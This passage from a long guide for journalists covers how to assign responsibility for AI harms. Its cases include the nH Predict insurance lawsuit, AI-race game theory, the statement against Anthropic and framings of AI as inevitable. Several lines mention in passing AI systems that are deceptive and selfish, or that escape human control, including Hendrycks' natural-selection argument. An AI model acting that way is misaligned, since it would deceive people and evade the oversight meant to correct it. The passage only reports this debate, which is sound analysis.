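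Many posts about the lawsuit say the AI has a "90% error rate". Potter traces the number to the families' complaint, which bases it on the share of challenged denials that patients eventually overturned. He also reports the allegation that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 9,980. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show how often the tool was wrong. A reversal also does not show that the tool caused the denial, which is the point in dispute. A post could accurately say that the families allege about nine in ten patients who appealed won.

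A target for the length of rehabilitation stays is better evidence of a decision. The health news site STAT reported that internal documents set a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, as InsuranceNewsNet recounts in *Minnesota judge*. The families, citing STAT, also allege that managers disciplined and dismissed employees who didn't follow the model, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. If both are true, UnitedHealth's defence could be literally correct but misleading, because a human would have signed each denial while under pressure to meet the target and at risk of punishment for disagreeing with the program. A reporter could test this by asking how often reviewers departed from the prediction and what happened to them afterwards.

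In the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the families argue that the use of nH Predict caused members to overpay for their insurance. Winning on that theory would not establish that the program caused a particular patient's death.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson proposed judging each person separately. He rejected placing all responsibility on the person at the top, because subordinates often have real choices. He also rejected placing it on the organisation as a whole, because this can blame people who had no part in the decision and let those who did escape individual blame.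 Under his test, a person is responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and they did not act from excusable ignorance or under compulsion. The questions about knowledge and alternatives in the reporter's procedure are a rough version of this test.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem from that of many hands, where there are too many candidates for blame. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so for some harms nobody has enough control to be responsible.

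Matthias's conclusion depends on how much control responsibility requires. A drug company can be responsible for skipping a trial even if it cannot predict which patient will have a rare reaction. Killoran and Park reply that investigators in aviation and pharmaceuticals can rarely trace an outcome completely, yet they can still assign responsibility for decisions about design, deployment and oversight. Anthropic's choice of live websites for the Philadelphia test is one such decision.

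The responsibility gap is real when everyone took reasonable care and nobody could have foreseen the harm. A reporter who finds such a case should say so instead of blaming someone who played a minor part. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes being to blame from having to account for what happened and from having a duty to prevent it next time. An executive who is not to blame may still have to explain the harm to the public and keep it from happening again.

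Killoran and Park also suggest that public anger at a machine can help investigators find the human decisions behind it. When people complain that they don't know how a system works, it probably lacks transparency. When they complain that it overruled them, the institution using it may have given it too much authority. When they call its behaviour an outrage, it has probably crossed a moral line that its designers and users should have respected. This proposal comes from an opinion article and is untested, but it gives a reporter somewhere to begin. The complaint in the nH Predict case is mostly about being overruled, so a reporter would look at the insurer's instructions to its staff more than at the mathematics of the prediction.

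### Competition as a defence

Some writers think that even a well-documented account of a decision can mislead readers if anyone in the same position would have made the same choice. Suppose a chief executive holds back a model until testers have finished. Customers leave for a rival that released its model at once, the board appoints someone else, and the new executive releases the model. A profile of either executive would leave out the competitive pressure that led to the release. Worse, readers might conclude that removing one bad leader or punishing one company would solve the problem, when a competitor would take that company's place.

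Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies A and B each choose whether to race to build more powerful AI or to halt. Each earns 4 from its existing products if both halt, and 5 if both race. If only one races, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. Each company that races also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company 30, which lowers each company's expected earnings by 3.

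| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: −3, B: 7 |
| **A races** | A: 7, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B halts, A gets 7 by racing and 4 by halting. If B races, A loses 1 by racing and 3 by halting. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and each loses 1, although each would have gained 4 if both had halted. This can happen even if neither company is unusually greedy or careless.

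Some companies' behaviour fits this account. When Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider retreat. When several companies change in the same direction, a common pressure is a more plausible explanation than separate failures of character, although companies also copy one another.

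But the result depends on the numbers. If each company would lose more than 60 in the disaster, instead of 30, halting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. An executive who says that AI could kill everyone, and who races anyway, must believe something that isn't in the table. Perhaps the executive thinks that the company adds much less than 10 points to the danger, or that its presence makes the race safer. A reporter can ask which it is and what evidence supports it. Anthropic's answer is close to the second. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company has tried to create a "race to the top on safety" in which AI companies compete to be careful. A pseudonymous critic, CA23 (2026), concedes in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success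 helps it influence policy.

Competitive pressure can also explain a choice without excusing it. Thompson did not accept an official's claim that someone else would have done the same thing as a general excuse, since the official still did it. If a factory owner locks the fire exits to stop theft, most people would blame the owner for a fatal fire even if rival owners did the same. How much the pressure excuses depends on how much the company would have lost by resisting it. Bankruptcy is a better excuse than a smaller market share, and internal forecasts may show which one the executives expected.

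Firms also help set the rules under which they race. Suppose a government imposed a fine of 4 on any company that raced. Racing alone would then bring in 3, less than the 4 from halting, and racing against a racer would lose 5, more than the 3 lost by halting. Both companies would halt, and both would be better off than before. A company that says it is trapped ought to welcome such a rule, so its lobbying is evidence about whether it means what it says. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes as So8res, makes this point in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He is unsure whether building a dangerous technology more safely than the competition can be moral, but he argues that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances.

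A bill that Anthropic drafted shows how hard such evidence can be to interpret. In October 2026, someone gave the press a version of the text, which the company had sent to a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, wrote that policymakers had asked Anthropic to put its published policy ideas into legislative language. He said the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because some of chief executive Dario Amodei's ideas on pacing AI development were too new. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he adds that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing.

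Neither reading proves a motive, since a company may support a rule because it burdens smaller rivals, or oppose one because it is poorly drafted. But the text shows what Anthropic was prepared to propose, and a reporter can compare that with its executives' public statements that month. A company has a weaker claim to be a victim of rules it helped write.

### People and structures

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) tells the story of OpenAI through named people. Hao, a technology journalist, interviewed about 260 people, including many current and former OpenAI employees. She reconstructs the days in November 2023 when the board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, and she follows his arguments with colleagues such as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati. She also visits people far removed from the company's leadership, including Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing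 text for OpenAI and Chileans who opposed a data centre. This method is good at showing that decisions had alternatives, because readers meet the colleagues who argued for those alternatives and lost.

A vivid central character can also make an industry look like the product of one personality, and a reader may wonder whether Google would have behaved any differently if OpenAI's board had succeeded in removing Altman. Hao guards against this with the metaphor in her title, which compares AI companies to empires that take land, labour and resources from weaker people. The case against a named company also needs accurate numbers. Hao overstated a planned Google data centre's water use, relative to that of the local population, by a factor of about 1,000 because of a mistake over units, which she later corrected.

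Other writers focus on the structural causes of AI risk. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), object that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse directs attention to the last step before a harm. They want analysts to look further back, at the incentives that put people in a position to make the mistake. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, goes further in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). His argument, which doesn't depend on anyone intending harm, is that competition between companies and between armed forces will favour selfish and deceptive AI systems through a process like natural selection.

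Writing that blames a structural cause, such as competition between companies, points to something nobody can question or hold responsible, and it may not show that the cause affected anyone's decision. Such a claim needs documents as much as an accusation against a person does. A message in which a manager cites a rival's release date as the reason to shorten testing would support both kinds of story, since it identifies the pressure and the person who gave way to it.

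### The statement against Anthropic

Hendrycks has moved between the two approaches. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, his centre and many scientists, lawyers and technology figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and public support. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". The introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. The signers therefore single out Anthropic because of how it describes itself, and do not argue that it is the most dangerous company.

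The statement's signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the leaders of several groups that campaign for a pause. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they also include Guillaume Verdon, founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. This mix makes it harder to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but it doesn't show that the signers examined the evidence or that they want the same remedy.

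The Center for AI Safety's pages give different accounts of its role in the statement. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes the centre as having "joined" a coalition. In the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that the centre led the statement, which had more than 1,000 signers within a week. The statement's website lists the centre's email addresses as contacts. For a reporter, "a statement led by the Center for AI Safety" is therefore a more informative description than "a statement by leading scientists".

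The charges need different kinds of evidence. Constantin reports that the centre accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage. A reporter can check this accusation against the company's share prospectus. Anthropic did weaken its safety policy in February, but the signers' claim that it did so "quietly" is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's interview in *Time*. To check the charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, a reporter would need to read more than one of its letters to legislators, because in 2024 the company first asked for amendments to narrow California's SB 1047 and later wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. "Reckless" is a judgment and "safe AI company" has no agreed definition, so neither can be simply true or false, but a news report can attribute both to the signers.

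Anthropic's closest published answer to the statement is the spokesperson's comment to Nolan about a race to the top, which responded to safety critics in general. The spokesperson added that the company remains true to its vision of AI systems that put safety and humans at the centre. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic said in September that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Anthropic was replying to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. A reporter can use either remark with its date and context, but would be wrong to present it as a reply to the statement.

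Nolan's article also shows how an accusation can grow through secondhand reports. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told her that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. The quotation is good evidence of what Adler says these researchers think, but it is not independent evidence about the company. Readers also don't learn who the researchers are or how many he has in mind.

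### Proof and the Axios dispute

A week after the statement, Axios and Amodei disagreed over a subtler kind of naming, which is saying who holds an opinion. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decisions to superintelligent AI. It cited earlier remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. It also quoted Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, in favour of keeping humans in charge, although neither had named Anthropic.

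Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, as Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task for them. Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, less than nine hours after the original article, but stood by its report. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

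Much of the dispute comes from running three claims together:

- Some employees hold the view. Interviews with those employees can support this, and Amodei's denial does not contradict it.
- Amodei holds the view. This depends on his earlier remarks in full and on whether they concerned government or particular tasks.
- Anthropic holds the view. This would need a policy, a plan or a statement on the company's behalf. Anthropic told Axios that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight, which is evidence against it.

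Axios's page headline, "AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will", leaves open who holds the view. The title Axios supplied for link previews uses the phrase "Anthropic vision", which attributes the view to the whole company. A person who saw only the preview would have read the claim with the least support. "Surrendering" is also a problem, because people who favour giving AI more decisions would probably not describe their position that way. "Some Anthropic staff favour giving AI more power over decisions" would have matched the reporting better, though it would have attracted fewer readers.

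### Right of reply and defamation

Journalists should diligently seek a response from anyone they accuse, according to the Society of Professional Journalists' code. Ofcom normally requires British broadcasters to give people accused of wrongdoing an appropriate and timely chance to respond. A useful request sets out each allegation, the evidence for it and a deadline. Asking "Did anyone at your company see this test result before March 3?" is more likely to produce a fact than asking "Do you take safety seriously?", which will produce a slogan. A refusal to comment is not an admission, but even a hostile answer can help. UnitedHealth's court filing consists mostly of denials, yet its admissions establish several facts that a reporter would otherwise have had to prove.

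A reply can also correct a flawed comparison between companies. When Axios reported on the safety pledges, the French developer Mistral replied that the study behind the article penalised companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Readers could then consider whether a low score reflected carelessness or a different way of distributing AI.

Defamation law protects publishers more in some countries than in others. In the United States, since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and the cases that extended it, a public figure who sues must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Private people usually have to prove only negligence. A famous chief executive would therefore have to prove much more than an unknown engineer.

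English law is less favourable to the publisher. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation, and a company must show serious financial loss. A publisher relying on truth as a defence must then prove that the statement is substantially true. The act also protects honest opinion that indicates its factual basis, and publication that the publisher reasonably believed to be in the public interest. Records of the reporting, including the request for a reply, help support the public-interest defence.

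"The executives knew that the tool was usually wrong" is a factual claim about what people were thinking, and a publisher may have to defend it in court. "The roll-out was reckless", placed after documented facts, is easier to defend as opinion. Both countries also protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings, so "the families allege in court" is safer than repeating the allegation as fact. This protection does not usually cover allegations the reporter adds.

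### The safety of people named

Some people have threatened or attacked those they hold responsible. In November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay in their offices after a threat that it linked to a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it remained committed to nonviolence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt, and police soon arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors said he was carrying a document that warned of AI's danger to humanity and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

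Altman suggested that critical writing had made the attack more likely. Days earlier, *The New Yorker* had published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether people could trust him. In a post, Altman called the article "incendiary" and wrote that he had underestimated the power of words and narratives. He did not say there that the attacker had read it, and the document prosecutors described was about human extinction, while the article was mainly about Altman's honesty. Others blamed people who warn that AI may kill everyone. That explanation fits the document better but does not establish which text, if any, influenced the attacker, or whether he would have found another cause without it.

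An editor can take the danger of violence seriously without accepting Altman's suggestion. If that danger were enough to stop an article, the most powerful people in the industry would be the hardest to investigate. The killing of Brian Thompson, the head of UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024 is a reason to take particular care with the nH Predict story. This applies especially to figures like the 90% error rate, which make the accusation sound more certain than it is. A claim that a named person is knowingly killing people needs proof that the person knew, as well as proof of harm.

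An editor should decide separately whether to include details that help someone find a person. A chief executive's name and the email in which that executive approved a release are evidence. The editor can remove a home address, a photograph of the front door or the name of a child's school without weakening the report, because such details are hardly ever evidence.

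## Writing about the future as fixed or as open

Inevitability framing presents AI development or its results as something nobody can prevent. An article can easily name the executive behind an early release, implying that the executive could have waited, and also call advanced AI inevitable, implying that waiting would have made no difference. Parts of the inevitability claim may be true, but "inevitable" has several meanings, and a writer with evidence for only the most modest one can leave readers believing the rest.

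### Three meanings of "inevitable"

"Advanced AI is inevitable" can mean that people are able to build it, that someone will build it, or that nobody can steer its effects.

Whether people can build it is an engineering question, and the evidence includes what existing systems do, how fast they are improving and whether anyone knows of a barrier. Recent progress has made the claim that people can build it much easier to defend than it was a few years ago. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that AI agents became able to automate hours-long software tasks in 2025, and that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack at the level of a nation-state.

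A trend line on its own is weaker evidence. The American historian Henry Adams saw that coal output kept doubling, generalised this into a law of acceleration, and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, include his case in a history of such predictions and distinguish people who think AI is certain to transform society from people who think it is likely to. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has called the merger of human and machine intelligence our "destiny", is in the first group. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is in the second, because he names two conditions, that current trends continue and that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is technically feasible. A reporter can defend Bostrom's version more easily, since readers can see what would make it false.

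Whether someone will build superintelligence depends on what people choose. Cloning a person is probably possible, since scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, but nobody has shown that they have done it. To argue that someone will build superintelligence, a writer needs to know who has the money, chips and staff, whether they would continue if their rivals stopped, and whether any government could detect and stop them.

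A writer who claims that nobody can steer a technology's effects would have to show that places that made different choices got the same results. The results often differ. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany shut its last three in 2023. The hospital in the invented example could likewise have required a clerk to approve each merge. The claim could become true of an AI system that had escaped human control, but the people who most fear that outcome usually argue that companies can still decide not to build such a system.

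### Coverage in three countries

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen analysed coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, their findings challenge the common claim that journalists have systematically hyped AI. The coverage showed fascination with systems such as ChatGPT but also conflict among governments, companies, experts and citizens, and all three papers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

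Magalhães and Smit call the pattern they found "open-ended technological inevitability". The newspapers treated it as settled that someone would build and spread AI and that it would have an impact, but left open what it would do and who would control it. A reporter working within this pattern can write a critical article about regulation without asking whether a company should build the product. Dodds and colleagues make the same complaint in *AI hype in journalism*, an editorial in the journal that published the study.

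Magalhães says that newspaper journalists "ended up serving the interests of Big Tech" by presenting AI as inevitable. He accepts that large technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but he does not think this justifies the coverage. He says journalists could, and arguably should, have given more space to people who have long called for radical resistance to how companies develop and release AI.

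The factual part of his judgment, that the coverage served the companies, needs evidence of its effect on readers, investors or legislators, which an analysis of newspaper articles cannot supply. The ethical part is stronger. If the papers left out people who opposed the technology altogether, they treated an open dispute as if it lay in what Hallin called the sphere of consensus. But an editor who accepts this still has to decide how much space each objection deserves, and can reasonably give more to one that comes with evidence. The study also ends in September 2023, so it cannot show whether newspapers still write this way.

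### What senators heard

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for similar assumptions in the United States Senate. In 2023 and 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of recorded testimony. Leach sorted passages from the hearings by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

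William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer Nvidia, made the plainest claim of inevitability. "The AI genie is already out of the bottle," he told the senators, because algorithms are widely published and anyone can send software across the world at the press of a button. This is a good reason to think that nobody can withdraw existing AI, but a poor reason to think that nobody can prevent more powerful models. Training those takes large numbers of the chips that Dally's company sells, which, unlike software, have to be physically shipped.

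Leach finds the same assumption in the testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman contrasted giving people and institutions time to adjust to the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. He did not mention the option of not building it. Leach infers the assumption from this omission and acknowledges that Altman never called AI inevitable.

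Senator Cory Booker also said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Some experts wanted to pause AI development, but Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush without rules. Two of those experts, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified at the same hearing. They had signed an open letter in 2023 that asked all AI laboratories to pause training more powerful systems for at least six months.

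Leach argues that industry influence led the senators to rule out laws that would slow AI. The evidence for this is mixed. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the phrase from Dally. Leach writes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, but the paper lists only eight of the 21 witnesses solely in that category, and five more with present or former ties to it. Believing in inevitability also seems to have led people to rule out a halt more than regulation. At the first hearing, Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models and could withdraw the licence. Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed their own licensing system in September 2023.

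Leach also points out a contradiction in the industry's case. Its representatives described AI as unstoppable, but warned that anything beyond light regulation could hold it back. A reporter who hears both claims from the same witness can ask which laws would slow development and by how much, because a witness who gives a figure concedes that laws can slow it.

### Predictions that affect their own outcome

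Blumenthal was right that the pause would not happen. But unlike an astronomer predicting an eclipse, a senator who predicts what Congress or the industry will do can influence the outcome, for instance by introducing a bill. When a reporter quotes such a prediction from someone with that kind of power, the obvious next question is what that person intends to do.

Predictions can also influence people who read them. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in transformative AI creates competitive pressure to build it first. An investor who thinks that someone will build it within five years has a reason to fund the company most likely to win, and the funding makes the forecast more plausible. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) examines 31 prominent texts about AI, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. It classes 13 as enthusiastic,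 10 as catastrophist and five as critical, while three present several views. It concludes that such writing relies on assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic intervention. Because it covers only prominent texts, it doesn't show how common these assumptions are in ordinary news.

A warning can help prevent what it predicts if people act on it. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. After his warning, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. Kennedy gave the warning partly to prevent the outcome, so it would be unfair to count it simply as a failed forecast.

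### The case for inevitability

The strong argument that someone will build much more powerful AI relies on incentives, not on a law of history. In the earlier payoff table for two AI companies, each can do better by racing, whatever its rival does. A national government can change those payoffs with a fine, but no government can fine companies in both the United States and China. Each country may fear that the other would use a pause to catch up, and neither can check that the other is keeping a promise to stop unless it has some way to see what happens inside the other's data centres.

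Falling costs make a ban harder to enforce over time. Suppose that training a dangerous model costs $1 billion today and that better chips and methods halve the cost every year. It would cost $125 million after three years and about $1 million after ten. A ban that at first had to restrain a few giant companies would eventually have to restrain thousands of organisations. Open weights add to the difficulty because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can download a copy, and the developer cannot recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

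Some people who would like a global pause take this argument seriously enough to plan for failure. In *Against SURA* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two plans. Under the preferred one, governments agree to a pause that ideally lasts for decades. Under the second, which is for a world where the race continues, leading companies that care about safety would stop for as long as their joint lead allowed, perhaps two or six months, and use the time for research on making AI safe. Alexander does not say that the race is bound to continue, and a reporter should not present the second plan as a prediction that it will.

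The argument from incentives shows that preventing powerful AI forever would be very hard, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that nobody could delay it. Open weights make existing models permanent, but the next model still has to be trained. In the invented example, the cost stays above $100 million for three years, during which a government would have relatively few organisations to watch.

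### The case against it

Katja Grace, a researcher who has surveyed AI experts about the future of the field, made the best-known argument against inevitability in her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that people who feared extinction from AI had given little thought to slowing it down, and that many assumed nobody could. She pointed out that societies often slow or forgo valuable technologies, such as nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and vaccine trials. She also challenged the comparison with an arms race, in which the winner gains something. If AI is likely to kill everyone, including whoever builds it, building it first would bring no benefit, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to stop.

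One of her precedents comes from biology. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they feared creating new pathogens. Scientists generally complied until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued its own guidelines the next year and later relaxed them as the risks came to look smaller.

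This shows that researchers can stop promising work before anyone is hurt, but the moratorium lasted about seven months, so it doesn't show that they can stop for long. Most of the researchers depended on public grants and few companies had money at stake yet, whereas AI developers have investors who expect a return.

*The AI Ban We Need* (Miotti, 2025) uses the recovery of the ozone layer as a precedent. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, and this time large companies did lose a product. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence, although more limited AI systems might provide some of the benefits its supporters hope for.

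China's record on gene editing complicates the argument that it would never restrain its own scientists. In 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Chinese authorities condemned the work, and a court sent him to prison the following year. But the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret bioweapons programme. A writer who mentions only the cases where restraint worked makes it look easier than it is.

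The supply of chips may be the strongest practical reason to think governments have some power over AI development. Frontier developers need enormous numbers of specialised chips. Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells commercially. To limit the training of powerful models, a government could therefore start by regulating a few companies instead of millions of programmers. The United States has used this concentration of suppliers to restrict sales to China since 2022. The restrictions also give China a reason to build its own industry, so the advantage may not last.

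Even some opponents of a pause think that one could work. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on improving chips and a surge of investment, and that investors who lost momentum might not return, so a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter", a long period of little funding. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks a halt is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, and compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who fears never getting warm again. The two disagree about how easily development would restart, but neither thinks it is unstoppable. Heads of AI companies have also called for a slowdown, which would make little sense if they thought it impossible.

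*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026), which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. Because this ability comes in degrees, reporters can ask how long a given group of companies or countries could hold back, and what would help them hold back longer. These questions are more useful than whether AI is inevitable, and easier to investigate.

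A conditional pause would test the claim that "someone else will build it." Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes such a pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026). A company stops its work on more capable models and starts again if its rivals do not follow. He admits that the company would have to rely on ambiguous evidence when deciding whether to restart, which companies are not used to doing. Still, a rival that had promised to stop if others did would have to decide whether to keep its promise.

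### How one percentage hides a decision

Forecasts of AI disaster often appear as a single percentage. That number combines at least two others:

P(harm) = P(built) × P(harm if built)

P(built) is the chance that someone builds the dangerous system, and P(harm if built) is the chance of disaster once it exists. The formula assumes that this kind of harm cannot happen if nobody builds the system. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each tell a reporter that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30%. They have different reasons, with invented numbers:

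| | P(built) | P(harm if built) | P(harm) | If a law cuts P(built) by 20 points | If research cuts P(harm if built) by 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100% | 30% | 30% | 24% | 10% |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 18% |
| Chloe | 40% | 75% | 30% | 15% | 22% |

Ana thinks someone will certainly build the system unless the law intervenes, but that it will probably be safe. She estimates that the law lowers the risk by 6 points and the research by 20. Chloe thinks companies will probably not build the system, but that it would be very dangerous if they did. She estimates that the law lowers the risk by 15 points and the research by 8. "Experts see a 30% risk of AI catastrophe" would be accurate but would leave out everything they disagree about, including what to do.

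In practice, one policy can change both numbers. A law that delays the system may also give researchers time to make it safer. A ban that stops careful companies but not careless ones could lower P(built) and raise P(harm if built). Someone who thinks the world needs advanced AI to escape other dangers would also want to count the harm that happens without it. wolajacy, who considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction, would object to any forecast that left this harm out.

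A single percentage is enough for some decisions. The headline of The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) continues "should I invest in a pension?", and the summary line puts humanity's odds of survival at almost 90%. The overall number is the right one for a decision about a pension, because one saver can do very little to change those odds. A legislator needs to know how the risk would change under different laws. Voters, who elect legislators, need to know this too, and an article that gives only the overall number doesn't tell them.

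The mathematician Timothy Gowers treats the probability of extinction from AI as something people can change. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he did not know how worried to be. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. That is one-thousandth of the world's population, so he means 0.1 percentage points. If he meant a 0.1% reduction in an existing 10% risk, the figure would be about 800,000. A reporter who repeats such a number should say which kind of reduction it is.

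### Irving's 50%

A month before his post on pauses, Irving published *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* in *Time* (Irving, 2026). He puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, and says in the same sentence that "our actions over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome". He adds that he is not claiming precision and that the number reflects fundamental disagreements that nobody is likely to settle in time. He thinks people should pause AI development now.

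If Irving is right that people's actions will decide the outcome, his 50% describes his uncertainty about what they will do as well as about the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 90% if companies continue and 10% if governments stop them, and that the two are equally likely. The overall risk is then half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%. It would also be 50% if the danger were 50% whatever anyone did, but that would contradict Irving's sentence.

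*Time*'s summary of the essay, which appears when people share the link, quotes the sentence up to the 50% but omits the part about human actions. The words "Until It's Too Late" in the headline make the essay sound more pessimistic, although Irving argues that people should act before they have the answers. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest published about an hour later, carried the headline "TIME Essay Warns of 50% Chance Superintelligent AI Kills Humanity". Only its text reported that Irving claimed no precision, thought human actions affect the odds and wanted a pause. The digest left out his statement that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome.

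That headline is also ambiguous. Some readers will take it to mean that superintelligent AI would have a 50% chance of killing everyone if it existed, which is P(harm if built). Irving was describing P(harm), the chance that it happens at all. The two numbers are equal only if someone is certain to build it. In an interview that Tom Reed summarised in August 2026, Irving said that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but that progress might take 10 to 20 and he hopes it does. He also thought that AI companies had plausible plans for making it safe but little evidence that the plans would work on systems that powerful. The first remark bears on whether superintelligence will be built and the second on the risk if it is, and a profile of Irving could report them separately.

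A short news item has room for the whole claim:

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at about 50%. He says what people do in the next two to ten years will determine whether that happens, and he wants AI development paused now.

If the headline has room for only one idea, "Scientist who sees 50% risk of AI extinction calls for pause" keeps the number and shows that Irving thinks people can change it.

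### AI 2027

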